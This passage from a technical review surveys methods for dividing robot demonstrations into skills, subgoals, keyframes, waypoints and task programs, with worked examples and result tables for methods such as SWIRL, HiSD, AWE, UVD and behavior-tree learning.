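The group's later method, sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning (SWIRL, unrelated to the mouse method of that name), also discards any cluster that is missing a transition from even one recording. This removes a fumbled grasp by one demonstrator in fifteen, but it also removes a genuine step that one demonstrator skipped.

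HIRL then adds to the state a record of which regions the robot has reached, much like the extra bit in the corridor, and runs ordinary IRL on the larger state. SWIRL can also build a reward for each segment from recorded states alone:

$$R_i(s) = -(s-\mu_i)^\top C_i\,(s-\mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the center of the next region and Cᵢ is the inverse covariance of the states in the segment. Suppose the position of a demonstrator's blade has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm across a line and 2 cm along it. The penalty is then 4 for being 0.2 cm off the line and only 1 for stopping 2 cm short. The reward gives the most weight to whatever the demonstrators did most consistently, whether or not they cared about it.

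In a simulated parallel-parking task, HIRL's rewards led to an 80% success rate in 32% fewer steps than rewards from maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that fits one reward. The advantage was larger when the researchers hid the car's speed. Without the speed, the car's states while pulling forward and while reversing look similar, but they require different actions. In SWIRL's version of this test, with five demonstrations, the segmented policy parked successfully 95% of the time after 250,000 steps, compared with less than 10% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for maximum entropy IRL.

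The group also tested SWIRL on a surgical robot that had to grasp a sheet of gauze, lift it and pull it flat. From 15 demonstrations, SWIRL found four segments, corresponding to reaching, grasping, lifting and straightening. A policy that copied the whole task never grasped the gauze and scored −7,591, where higher scores mean flatter gauze. Copying each segment separately completed the task and scored −3,516, and practice with SWIRL's rewards raised this to −3,110. About nine-tenths of the improvement over copying the whole task therefore came from dividing it into segments.

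### Short descriptions

CompILE, which Kipf and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns segment boundaries and skills together. One network estimates from the recording where the first segment ends and which code describes its skill. A second network must reproduce the segment's actions from that code and the states. This repeats for each remaining segment, and training adjusts the boundaries and codes to improve the reproduction. CompILE must be given the number of segments and their average length beforehand, as Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*.

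Accurate reproduction alone cannot determine the boundaries. Suppose a walker starts in cell 1 and crosses the corridor four times, making 16 moves, and suppose that each skill is a fixed string of moves. One skill per move, one skill per crossing and one skill for the entire recording all reproduce the moves perfectly, so their likelihoods are equal. They differ in how many bits it takes to write down the skills and then the sequence of labels. Storing a move takes one bit, and so does choosing between two skills:

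| Segmentation | Bits for the skills | Bits for the labels | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One skill per move | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| One skill per crossing | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| One skill for everything | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The calculation ignores the small amount of information needed to record each skill's length. The natural segmentation is the shortest only because crossings recur. After two crossings, the totals would be 10, 10 and 8, and a single skill would be the shortest.

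Jiang and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2022 with LOVE (Learning Options via Compression), which combines the likelihood with a penalty on the number of bits needed to encode a recording's skill labels. The penalty discourages switching to a new skill at every step. In the table, however, the labels take no bits when one skill covers everything, so a label penalty also needs a limit on the number or complexity of the model's skills.

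Another way to avoid trivial segmentations is to set a target for segment length. Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, begin with videos that have no recorded actions. An existing network summarizes the change between nearby frames as a "latent action". Their model, HiLAM, learns to predict the next latent action and places a boundary wherever

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\theta_t\right) \ge 0.5$$

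where θₜ is the angle between learned vectors for steps t − 1 and t. A cut therefore occurs when the vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. A further penalty controls the average length of the segments, so the level of detail is partly the researchers' choice.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-stage robot tasks, HiLAM succeeded 94% of the time after training on videos of people, compared with 67% without that training. A policy without skills reached 91% when it learned from latent actions taken from the same videos, so most of the gain came from the videos, and the skills added about three points.

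### Scoring a segmentation

Most studies compare inferred segments with reference labels from people or from a simulator. Frame accuracy is the share of time steps with the correct label. Boundary F1 counts an inferred boundary as a hit if it falls within a chosen tolerance of a reference boundary that has no other match:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{inferred boundaries} + \text{reference boundaries}}$$

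Suppose a 100-frame recording has true boundaries at frames 20, 50 and 80, and a method places them at 21, 47 and 82. With a tolerance of one frame, only the first predicted boundary counts as correct, so F1 is 2/6 = 0.33. F1 rises to 0.67 with a tolerance of two frames and to 1 with a tolerance of three. Frame accuracy is 94% at every tolerance, because only six frames have the wrong label. Two studies that use different tolerances can therefore report very different F1 scores for equally good segmentations.

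Unsupervised methods produce numbered labels, and frame accuracy requires someone to decide which number corresponds to which reference skill. Mutual information avoids this step by measuring how much the inferred label Z reveals about the reference label Y:

$$I(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

If two skills are equally common, labels that match them perfectly share 1 bit of mutual information with them, however the labels are numbered. But giving each of 100 frames its own label also scores 1 bit. Dividing by the average entropy of the true skills and the assigned labels lowers the score of the 100 separate labels to 0.26, while the perfect labels still score 1.

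Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of frames that an inferred segment and a reference segment share, divided by the number that either one covers. In the example, the second segment runs from 21 to 47 rather than 20 to 50, so its IoU is 26/30, or 0.87. Cutting too often or too rarely lowers the IoU.

### Pieces that recur

BUDS (Zhu, Stone and Zhu, 2022) builds segments from the bottom up by repeatedly merging similar neighboring stretches of a recording. It then groups similar segments from different recordings into skills. In *TacUMI*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) decided against such methods for mounting cables because each skill in that task has an explicit definition, which the clusters might not match.

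*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents LOKI, a method that looks for behavior that recurs across tasks. Each recording must be labeled with its task. LOKI represents behavior with a set of codes tied to tasks. A movement close to one code is probably specific to its task, while a movement about equally close to several is probably common to many tasks. LOKI cuts a recording where the uncertainty about which code fits shifts. It then makes finer cuts where a second network's reconstruction error suddenly rises, and removes a finer cut if the pieces on both sides fall into the same cluster.

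Finally, LOKI forces all recordings of a task to have the same sequence of skills, so consistent labels are not evidence that the demonstrators all followed that sequence. LOKI imposes one order even if people can wash the cup and the plate in either order.

Harvey and colleagues' method, HiSD, needs only image features and a maximum number of skills, without actions or task labels. It assigns each frame to a skill by visual similarity and penalizes changing skills within a short time. It then reduces each recording to a string of skills and uses the compression algorithm Sequitur to find repeated sequences.

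For example, W T P S W T P might stand for collecting wood, making a table, making a pickaxe, collecting stone, and then the first three again. Sequitur replaces the repeated pair W T with a new symbol A, which gives A P S A P. It then replaces A P with B, which gives B S B, where B is a routine made of the three skills W T P. If the segmentation misreads the second T as X, the string becomes W T P S W X P, which contains no repeated pair, so Sequitur doesn't find the routine.

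Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on Minecraft and on Craftax, a simpler game inspired by it, with reference labels from changes in the game's state. They compared it with CompILE and with OMPN, another method that learns from actions. Both competitors received the actions and the true order of the subtasks. The scores are averages of two versions of IoU, one that matches skill labels separately in each recording and one that uses a single matching for all of them:

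| Recordings | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varied order | 59% | 27% | 32% |
| Craftax, six different goals | 62% | 49% | 56% |
| Minecraft, 14 types of skill | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 31% | 14% | 6% |

HiSD clearly outperforms CompILE for the stone pickaxe with varied order, but their uncertainty ranges overlap for the fixed order and for the six goals. The Minecraft comparison may also disadvantage the competing methods, because the researchers had to convert Minecraft's keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 separate actions for them.

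The comparison depends on the measure and on how labels are matched. With 14 skill types in Minecraft and labels matched within each recording, OMPN had slightly higher frame accuracy than HiSD, 54% against 51%, but a much lower IoU, 19% against 43%. A method can score well on frame accuracy by getting the most common skills right. On the six Craftax goals, HiSD's F1 for overlapping segments was 81% when labels were matched separately for each recording and 47% when a single matching was used for all recordings. HiSD often found the right segments but gave the same skill different labels in different recordings.

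Sequitur's sensitivity to errors affects the hierarchies. When the steps of the stone-pickaxe task always came in the same order, all 500 recordings should have produced the same hierarchy, but HiSD produced 36 different ones. In Minecraft it produced a different hierarchy for every recording, although the reference labels also varied considerably.

### Names, progress and touch

A vision-language model, which processes images and text, can use general knowledge of tasks to propose cuts. *Cortex* (2026) uses such a model to place rough boundaries in a few reference recordings. For the remaining recordings of a task, it takes an ordered list of K subtask names, such as "pick up the beaker", and finds the boundaries that minimize

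$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[E_k + \lambda_d\left(\frac{b_k-b_{k-1}}{T}-\rho_k\right)^2\right] + \lambda_m\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} m_{b_k}$$

Eₖ measures how poorly the frames between boundaries bₖ₋₁ and bₖ match subtask k. The second term penalizes a segment whose share of the recording's length T differs from the expected share ρₖ. The last term uses the amount of motion, m, to penalize cutting while the robot is moving quickly. Dynamic programming finds the best set of candidate boundaries without trying every combination.

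*Cortex* calls this process annotation-free because nobody marks boundaries by hand. But the list fixes the number and order of the subtasks, so if a demonstrator drops the beaker and picks it up again, the algorithm has to assign the second attempt to one of the listed steps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MobiAgent*, leave more to the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes boundaries in a recording and describes each clip. GPT-5.4 checks the proposal, then groups the descriptions into skills without a preset number. The prompts contain many predefined human priors, although Liu and colleagues say that the grouping uses none. Each clip must be either travel or a change to an object, picking up and placing must be separate clips, and different ways of placing an object must not become separate skills. The skills, such as "move to", "pick up" and "place in", largely follow from these rules.

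The check is also limited because, according to its prompt, GPT-5.4 reads only the text of the proposed segmentation, not the video. It can reject an impossible order, such as placing a can before picking it up, but it cannot detect a cut that comes two seconds late. The main benefit is speed. Processing 800 clips took about 0.82 hours, compared with an estimated 28.9 hours for a person watching at double speed.

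Learned progress can replace names. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, train a network to represent the objects in a scene so that corresponding stages of different demonstrations lie close together. Their reward is the negative distance to the average final scene:

$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

While a robot arm reaches for a shoe, this reward barely changes, because the network ignores the robot. When the shoe lands in the box, the reward jumps and GORDON marks a boundary, so the number of jumps determines the number of subtasks. In the three tasks that Protopapa and colleagues plotted, the inferred boundaries were close to the simulator's subtask endings. But the simulator also supplied the position and type of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images.

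GORDON cannot find a step that leaves the objects' positions unchanged, and some steps are hard to see. In Cheng and colleagues' cable-mounting task, the operator pulls a cable tight before pressing it into a clip, and the tension is barely visible. They equipped a handheld gripper with touch and force sensors and trained networks on recordings with a skill label for every frame. The best type of network labeled 76% of frames correctly with the camera alone, 91% with camera and touch, and 94% with force and hand position added. On recordings from remotely operated robots, which looked different from the training data, accuracy was 23% with the camera alone and 92% with camera, touch and force.

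This is good evidence that touch reveals boundaries a camera misses, though only for one task and with labels supplied. Errors on brief skills, however, barely lower the overall accuracy. Each release of the cable takes only two to five frames, and a trial has roughly 1,170 (about 70 seconds at 16.67 frames per second), so missing three releases entirely would lower frame accuracy by about one point. Cheng and colleagues also report F1 for each skill, and it was lowest for releasing.

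| Pipeline | Evidence for a boundary | What it needs in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWIRL | change in motion that recurs in every recording | successful demonstrations with the same order of steps |
| HiSD | change in appearance that lasts | maximum number of skills |
| LOKI | shift in code uncertainty or jump in reconstruction error | task label for each recording |
| Cortex | better match to the next named subtask | ordered list of subtask names |
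| MobiAgent | judgment of a vision-language model | rules for what counts as a skill |
| GORDON | jump in a learned reward | objects' positions and types |
| TacUMI | resemblance to labeled examples | skill label for every training frame |

### Better cuts and better robots

Harvey and colleagues measured both HiSD's segmentation accuracy and how well an agent performed using its skills. They turned the skills into policies, which required recordings with actions, and trained the agent to choose among them. In Craftax, the agent reached near-perfect performance at making a wooden pickaxe within about 30,000 steps, close to the result with reference labels, although HiSD's average IoU on the related stone-pickaxe recordings was 59% to 66%. In Minecraft, where HiSD's IoU was 38%, the agent collected a log in half of its attempts, compared with every attempt when using reference labels. Accurate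 cuts probably help, but moderately accurate ones can be enough for an easy task.

As with IDIL, a high success rate is only weak evidence of an accurate segmentation, because many other factors affect it. GORDON completed its four long tasks 74% of the time on average, against 49% for policies with hand-designed subtasks and rewards, but the two systems differed in their rewards as well as their segmentation. When Protopapa and colleagues kept the same segmentation but removed the bonus for completing each subtask, success at putting shoes in a box fell from 81.5% to zero.

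The robot systems that use language models have the same problem. MobiAgent succeeded in 65% of trials on four household tasks, but in only 10% without the component that checks whether each skill has worked. On a 14-step chemistry task, Cortex succeeded in 65% of trials, and the same low-level policy succeeded in 75% when a person chose the subtasks. Neither comparison varied the boundaries between skills. The gauze experiment came closer, since it used the same demonstrations with and without cuts, but it did not test whether cuts in slightly different places would have worked equally well.

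## Finding subgoal states: bottlenecks, keyframes and waypoints

A robot that can plan its own movements needs only the few states it should reach, not a label for every step of a demonstration. Researchers have looked for these states in the layout of the environment, the motion of the robot, the shape of its path and the images from its camera.

### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state that many successful paths must pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, searched for bottlenecks by comparing successful runs with failed ones. Their measure, diverse density, is high for a state that lies on or near every successful run and away from every failed one.

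In a simplified version, a state's score as a possible subgoal is the product of one factor per run. The factor is 0.9 if the run visits the state and succeeds, or does not visit it and fails, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose three runs pass through the doorway and succeed, and two fail without leaving the first room. The doorway scores 0.9⁵ = 0.59, while the starting cell, which all five runs visit, scores 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007. Without the failed runs, both would score 0.73. This is a problem when learning from demonstrations, which usually all succeed.

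Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, object that diverse density typically requires many successful runs and misses any bottleneck that is not on the way to the goal. They use the environment's transition graph instead, which links two states if an action can lead from one to the other. The betweenness of a state v is

$$\sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

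where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much the journey from s to t matters.

Suppose two rooms of 3 by 3 cells are joined by a doorway cell in the middle of the wall between them, every weight is 1, and each pair of cells is counted once. Every path between the rooms uses the doorway, so the doorway's betweenness is 9 × 9 = 81. The cell beside the doorway lies on every shortest path between the other 8 cells in its room and the 10 cells beyond it, which gives 8 × 10 = 80. Paths within the room add another 5, so this cell's betweenness is 85, higher than the doorway's.

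| Cell | Betweenness |
| --- | --- |
| Beside the doorway | 85 |
| Doorway | 81 |
| Center of a room | 44 |
| Far corner of a room | 1.3 |

Şimşek and Barto define subgoals as local maxima, so the subgoals here are the two cells on either side of the doorway. They got the same result in their own two-room grid.

They then gave a reinforcement learner options for reaching such subgoals. Across 100 tasks with random goals, it learned much faster than a learner with only ordinary actions. Options for reaching random states sometimes helped too, but much less. In tic-tac-toe, when paths ending in a win had a weight of 1 and all others had 0, the highest-scoring state was a position from which the player could set up a fork.

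This is good evidence that bottlenecks are useful places to be able to reach. It is not evidence that a particular demonstrator was trying to reach them, because betweenness depends on the environment and not on the recording. In the corridor, cell 3 has a betweenness of 4, cells 2 and 4 have 3, and cells 1 and 5 have 0, because nothing lies beyond them. The walker's two goals therefore get the lowest scores. Similarly, a courier has to go through a building's front door to reach a flat, but would happily use another entrance. (People may still plan their routes by way of bottlenecks, but that requires separate evidence.)

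### Gripper changes and pauses

Keyframe methods use the robot's own motion. *Q-attention* (James and Davison, 2021) marks a moment as a keyframe if the gripper opens or closes, or if the arm nearly stops. A gripper change usually means the robot has grasped or released something, and a stop often comes just before a grasp or at the start of a new phase.

The robot then learns to predict its pose at the next keyframe instead of its next small movement. Any moment in the demonstration can be a training example, with the following keyframe as the answer. *Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention* (2021) says keyframes are crucial for training because they show the network which parts of the scene to zoom in on. PerAct, the policy in *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), also predicts the next keyframe. Its paper's rule for identifying keyframes requires near-zero joint velocity *and* an unchanged gripper, which, taken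 literally, would exclude the moment of grasping.

*LA4VLA* (2026) measures how much the arm moves at each step, smooths the result and places a keyframe in the middle of each still interval. This can mark hesitation as a keyframe, because an operator who stops to look for a cup produces the same signal as one who stops to line up a grasp. The corridor walker has to stop to turn around in cell 5, so a velocity rule finds that goal. If the walker paused in cell 2 to read a message, the rule would mark cell 2 as well.

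Using only the gripper avoids this problem but misses other events. *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) marks the frame after each gripper change and the last frame of the recording. A robot that pours from a cup keeps its gripper closed throughout, so this rule misses the start and end of the pouring. *GravMAD* (2024) adds changes in the force on the gripper, but does not handle tool use well.

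Another option is to track the object's position. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) uses a single video of a person and places the moment of contact at the start of the first 50 consecutive frames in which the object is away from its original position. This avoids mistaking a hovering hand for contact, but it places contact too late if the person grips the object and waits before lifting it.

### The fewest points that rebuild the path

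Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, choose points from the shape of the path. Their method, Automatic Waypoint Extraction (AWE), finds the smallest set of visited states from which straight lines can rebuild the demonstration. (It is unrelated to the waypoint method that turns BNIRL's subgoals into options.) If W is the set of waypoints and f(W) is the path that joins them with straight lines, AWE solves

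$$\min_W |W| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{x \in \tau}\; \min_{\hat{x} \in f(W)} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \eta$$

Here τ is the recorded path, so no recorded state may be farther than η from the rebuilt path. Shi and colleagues limit the maximum error because the average error can be small even when the rebuilt path misses a critical state, such as the grasp.

Suppose a robot's hand moves through five points, with coordinates in centimeters: A (0, 0), B (1, 0.1), C (2, 0), D (2, 1) and E (2, 2). The tolerance η is 0.2 cm. AWE first tries a straight line from A to E, but C is 1.4 cm from that line. It then tries each intermediate point as a waypoint and solves the two halves in the same way:

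| Split at | First half | Second half | Waypoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | fits | misses C by 0.9 cm, so C is needed | A, B, C, E |
| C | fits, since B is only 0.1 cm off | fits | A, C, E |
| D | misses C by 0.9 cm, so C is needed | fits | A, C, D, E |

Splitting at C needs the fewest points, so AWE returns A, C and E. It uses dynamic programming, storing the best answer for each stretch of the path to avoid solving it again.

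Which points become waypoints depends on the tolerance η. At 0.05 cm, the small wobble at B becomes a waypoint, while at 1.5 cm even the corner at C does not. Shi and colleagues suggest adjusting η until there is roughly one waypoint for every eight recorded steps, so we can infer little from the number of waypoints about how many subgoals the demonstrator had.

They combined AWE with two existing imitation methods, diffusion policy for the nut task in the table and Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) for the other tasks. All the simulated results come from human demonstrations.

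| Task | Without AWE | With AWE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a cube between arms, simulated | 50% | 71% |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 20% | 30% |
| Handing over a screwdriver, real | 84% | 92% |
| Wiping a table, real | 92% | 96% |
| Making coffee, real | 36% | 64% |
| Placing a nut on a rod, simulated, 30 demonstrations | 44% | 62% |
| Same, 200 demonstrations | 95% | 95% |

AWE helps most when demonstrations are scarce or the task is difficult. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer decisions, since each prediction is a chance to make an error. AWE shortened the simulated two-armed demonstrations by a factor of seven to ten. That explanation could hold even if the waypoints weren't meaningful.

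They also had a simulated robot replay 200 recordings of lifting a cube by following only the selected points. AWE's points led to success more consistently than a similar number of points chosen by gripper changes and pauses, or at fixed intervals. But this test measures how well the points preserve the movement, which AWE optimizes.

Shi and colleagues argue that AWE finds important events anyway, because people tend to move in a straight line between objects and leave that line when they grasp or open something. The argument holds in the corridor, where AWE selects cell 5 as long as η is less than two cells. AWE also ignores a pause in cell 2, because a pause doesn't change the path.

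A curve, however, can require many waypoints even if nothing happens along it. Wiping once around a circle with a radius of 10 cm takes 10 straight segments at a tolerance of 0.5 cm and 23 at 0.1 cm. Conversely, if a courier rings a doorbell halfway along a straight street, a rule based only on position would not require a waypoint there. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies AWE to the position of a robot's hand to find candidate events for study, but acknowledges that this captures only events visible in the motion.

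### Plateaus in a video

*Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds subgoals from video alone. It uses an existing neural network that represents each image as a list of numbers. Some of these networks learned from short videos of people completing simple tasks, so the distance between the lists for the current and final images tends to shrink steadily as a task progresses. In a longer video with several subtasks, the distance no longer shrinks steadily. For example, opening a microwave may not bring the scene any closer to a final image in which the kettle has moved.

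UVD starts with the last frame as a subgoal and works backward. Suppose the distances from frames 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the final frame, 7, are 4.8, 5.0, 3.1 and 1.4. Going backward, the distance grows as expected back to frame 4 but falls at frame 3. UVD therefore makes frame 3 the previous subgoal and repeats the process from there, measuring distances to frame 3. In practice, it also smooths the distances and requires a minimum gap between subgoals.

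Zhang and colleagues tested UVD in a simulated kitchen where each demonstration manipulated four of seven objects. They trained policies on 16 orders of subtasks and tested them on those and 8 new ones. With one of the networks, success on familiar orders was 74% with or without UVD, but on new orders UVD raised success from 3.5% to 18.8% and the average share of subtasks completed from 24% to 57%.

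UVD's policy had an advantage because it received a series of intermediate images, while the standard policy received only the final one. The choice of frames also mattered, since policies trained with randomly chosen intermediate frames did worse than UVD. On three real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each, UVD raised the success rate from zero to between 15% and 25% when part of the task was already done.

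UVD can find only steps that change the image in a way the network can detect. It would probably miss the step of pulling a cable tight, which Cheng and colleagues needed touch and force sensors to detect reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested UVD only where everything relevant was visible to the camera, and they warn that its subgoals may not make sense for navigation.

### Learning conditions from instructions

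All these methods return particular states or frames, but a subgoal such as "have wood" is true in many states. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to learn such conditions from demonstrations paired with short descriptions, such as "collect-wood then craft-boat". The learner isn't told what the terms mean or when each part begins.

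For each term, a neural network G estimates whether its condition holds in a given state. The learner looks for the conditions and switching times that maximize

$$\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid s_i, v_i) + \sum_{\text{switches } v \to v'} \big[\log G_v(s) + \log(1 - G_{v'}(s))\big]$$

The first sum uses the Boltzmann rule to measure how sensible each action aᵢ is, given the current subgoal vᵢ and the rest of the task. The second measures how likely it is that the old condition is true and the next one is false whenever the subgoal changes. For example, if G gives "boat" a probability of 0.1, switching from wood to boat adds −0.21 to the score when G gives "wood" 0.9, but −2.41 when it gives "wood" 0.1. Another term in training favors conditions under which each demonstration fits its own description better than it fits other descriptions.

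Luo and colleagues then estimate which subgoals help achieve others by counting how often one comes true before another. If "wood" precedes "boat" in eight demonstrations, "axe" in six and "gold" in two, their weights as likely preconditions for "boat" are 8/16, 6/16 and 2/16. These counts record only order, so if every demonstrator happened to collect gold first, gold would look like a precondition for the boat even if it were unnecessary.

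They tested the method in Crafting World, a grid game about gathering materials and making things, and Playroom, a small room with obstacles and six objects. There were 400 demonstrations per task. The table shows success on new combinations of familiar subtasks:

| Method | Crafting World | Playroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational subgoals | 97.8% | 78.2% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.8% | 9.6% |
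| Behavioral cloning | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Behavioral cloning with the task's structure | 0.3% | 31.5% |

Part of this advantage comes from planning. The rational-subgoal agent used a model of the environment to search for a route, while the cloned policies acted without searching.

Luo and colleagues isolated the value of the subgoals better in another test, which gave a planner only a final goal that required four or five subgoals. The planner had to examine 4,311 possibilities to solve 70% of the problems when it had both the learned subgoals and their dependencies (the order in which subgoals help each other), compared with 19,220 when it had neither. It did worse with the subgoals alone than with neither, probably because it wasted time on unreasonable sequences.

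### Asking a person for the subgoals

A person can also name the subgoals directly. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call their version HI-IRL. It has four steps:

1. An expert gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the states that every route must include, such as the point where a car has to turn to enter a parking space.
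2. The learner infers a reward and tries to reach each subgoal in turn.
3. If it takes too many steps to reach one, the expert demonstrates only that part.
4. The learner updates the reward using both the new demonstration and its own failure.

Pan and colleagues tested HI-IRL on grids of 12 by 12, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells, and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. It generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than either ordinary IRL or a version in which the expert repeated the whole task after each failure. They plotted these savings but gave no numbers. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid, where they were likely to fall near a useful place, but not on the 16-by-16 grid.

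A shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations, and people only chose the subgoals. The experiments therefore show that good subgoals can reduce the number of demonstrated steps, but they don't show how much time a human expert would save overall.

HI-IRL also deliberately makes bottlenecks look valuable by using extra demonstrations to raise the reward around each subgoal. This works because, as Pan and colleagues point out, states that appear more often in demonstrations typically receive higher rewards. The resulting reward helps a car to park, but an observer who read it as a list of what the driver values would conclude that the driver values the turning point itself.

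### Keyframes in current robot policies

Keyframes remain common in robot learning, partly because they shorten long recordings. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) uses a vision model to reduce a demonstration of unscrewing a bottle cap to 13 keyframes, which another model can use while controlling a robot. The first model removes redundant pauses but keeps contacts and releases, so it can in principle distinguish hesitation from a grasp. *ARC* (2026) prompts a model to choose moments when something physically meaningful is visible, but the prompt fixes the number of keyframes in advance.

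Keyframes also serve as targets for policies that take images and instructions as input. H-VLA first predicts the robot's pose at the next gripper change and then generates the movements to get there. Peng and colleagues report that its success rate on a real two-armed robot was 10 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing policy in familiar conditions, and 47 points higher when objects were in new positions. But H-VLA also describes all movements relative to the camera and pretrains on about 183,000 recordings, so the keyframes may account for only part of the improvement.

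Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested directly whether a policy uses its waypoints. They extracted waypoints with AWE, added one at every gripper change and limited the distance between them. One 634-step recording yielded 45 waypoints, although it contained only four gripper changes. They then adapted an existing policy, π0.5, so that one part predicted waypoints and another generated the movements between them.

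This policy succeeded in 92% of trials on LIBERO-Long, the multi-stage tasks described earlier, but it hardly used the waypoints. When Xie and colleagues replaced each target position with the robot's current position, the policy's actions changed only 0.6% as much as when they redrew its random noise, and its success rate did not fall. The part that generated movements also received the images and instruction, which were apparently enough to complete the tasks.

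Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of that part and changed the training to discourage shortcuts. Success on LIBERO-Long rose to 96.2%, from 91.0% for an otherwise similar policy, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. Success rates on three tasks with a real two-armed robot stayed about the same. Waypoints can therefore still help a modern policy, at least in simulation, but a high success rate alone does not show that the policy uses them.

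## Inferring task programs, behavior trees and task hierarchies

A list of segments or waypoints describes one run of a task. Suppose someone clears a table by moving a cup and then a plate to a tray, then wiping the table. The list "cup, plate, wipe" doesn't specify what a robot should do with a third dish, whether the plate could have gone first, or what to do if the cup falls off the tray. A program can cover such cases because it can contain loops ("while there are dishes on the table, move one to the tray"), branches ("if it has food on it, scrape it first") and checks that a step has worked. It refers to the world through predicates, statements such as "the cup is on the tray" that are true or false in each state.

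### One task in three notations

A behavior tree, a format that originated in the games industry, chooses a robot's action again at every update. Each update starts at the top of the tree, and each node returns success, failure or "running". There are four basic types of node:

- A condition checks a predicate.
- An action does something, and returns "running" until it has finished.
- A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed.
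- A fallback runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not fail.

This tree clears the table:

```
Sequence
  Fallback
    Condition: cup on tray?
    Action: move cup to tray
  Fallback
    Condition: plate on tray?
    Action: move plate to tray
  Fallback
    Condition: table clean?
    Action: wipe table
```

If someone takes the cup off the tray, the first condition fails at the next update and the robot goes back to the cup. Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues point out in *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (2021) that a robot can also skip steps a person has already done. But this tree always tries the cup before the plate, although the task does not require that order.

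A hierarchical task network (HTN) can leave the order of subtasks open. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) defines an HTN as having primitive tasks, which are ordinary actions, and compound tasks, which "methods" break down into smaller ones. For example, a method could break "clear table" into "move cup", "move plate" and "wipe", and require only that wiping come last. Another method could break each "move" into picking up and placing. A planner then chooses an order that satisfies the constraints.

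A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies what earns reward, while a planner or learner chooses the actions. Topper and colleagues inferred machines of this kind from demonstrations. The reward machine for clearing the table has five states: nothing on the tray, only the cup, only the plate, both, and finished. Wiping the table earns a reward of 1 only in the "both" state. As with the courier's parcels, each extra dish roughly doubles the number of states, whereas the HTN needs only one more subtask.

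### From recordings to symbols

Inferring any of these structures usually involves the same steps:

1. Turn sensor data into predicates.
2. Find the preconditions and effects of each action.
3. Match corresponding actions across demonstrations.
4. Generalize over what varies.
5. Simplify the result.

Even a simple predicate such as "at" requires a threshold. In Gustavsson and colleagues' system, a carefully placed object is "at" its target if it lies within 5 cm of it, while a dropped object may land anywhere in a cylinder with a radius of 10 cm.

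For the second step, *CoBT* (2024) takes the facts that hold at the start of a segment as the action's preconditions and the facts that have changed by the end as its effects. After a single demonstration, the preconditions for picking up a cup might include "the radio is on". A demonstration with the radio off would show that the radio is irrelevant. Gustavsson and colleagues avoid inferring irrelevant preconditions by writing each action's preconditions and effects by hand.

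To match actions, they compare target positions measured from each object in the scene. Suppose three demonstrators put a cup next to a plate, but the plate is in a different place each time. Measured from the table, the three positions lie up to 4 cm from their average, but measured from the plate, they lie within 1 cm. The algorithm scores each cluster as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of points}}{\text{greatest distance from the mean}}$$

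The plate scores 3/1 = 3 and the table 3/4 = 0.75, so the robot learns to place the cup relative to the plate.

### When is the order free?

Generalizing includes deciding which steps must come in a fixed order. Gustavsson and colleagues record every ordered pair of actions and drop any pair that also occurs in reverse. Suppose one demonstration goes cup, plate, wipe and another goes plate, cup, wipe:

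| Possible constraint | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup before plate | holds | violated | dropped |
| cup before wiping | holds | holds | kept |
| plate before wiping | holds | holds | kept |

The learner concludes that the dishes can go in either order, but that wiping comes last.

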